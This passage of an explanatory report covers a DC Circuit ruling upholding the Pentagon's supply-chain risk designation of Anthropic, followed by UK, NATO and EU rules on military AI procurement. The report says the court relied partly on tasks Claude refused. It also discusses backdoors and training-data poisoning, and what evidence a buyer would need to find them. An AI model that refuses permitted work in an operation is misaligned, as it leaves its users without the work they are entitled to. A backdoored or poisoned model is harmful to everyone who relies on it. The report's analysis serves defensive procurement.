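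According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority relied partly on tasks that Claude had refused and on a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. It thought the department could reasonably worry that a critical system would "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, wrote that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

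Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government abandoned its claim during the case that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The article also says that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited.

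The government's concern about reliability is reasonable, since a model that refuses a task during an operation fails its user whatever the reason. A vendor's control over training also makes both restrictions and backdoors possible, but a buyer needs different evidence for each. It can find a declared restriction by reading the contract and giving the model realistic tasks, then decide whether to negotiate or choose another vendor. Evidence of compromise could include a working trigger, a file that doesn't match its signature, or signs that someone had broken into the vendor's systems. The designation provides no such evidence about Claude and no information about the security of the models that replaced it.

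The order under the second law remains in force for defence contractors. Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. No decision has been reported yet.

### Rules in allied countries

The UK Ministry of Defence governs its use of AI mainly through JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI published in November 2024. The directive covers governance, safety, security and ethics throughout a system's life, and it makes designated senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry. Like the US department's internal instructions, it applies to the ministry's own people and to vendors only through their contracts. A British programme team, like an American one, must therefore turn general duties into contract terms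 that a vendor can meet and an inspector can check.

In 2021, NATO members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI, including traceability and reliability, but these do not prescribe contract clauses. NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System in 2025 and has published little about the contract's terms.

Lugo and Davis suggest that the US department could learn from the AI laws of the European Union and South Korea, which turn broad principles into duties for vendors. They also note that partner countries have modelled their own reforms on American procurement, so gaps in the US rules could spread to allies. The EU's AI Act offers a European army limited help, because it does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An army can still read the public summary of training data that the act requires from developers of general-purpose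 models sold in the EU. However, the summary describes the main sources too broadly to reveal a few hundred poisoned documents.
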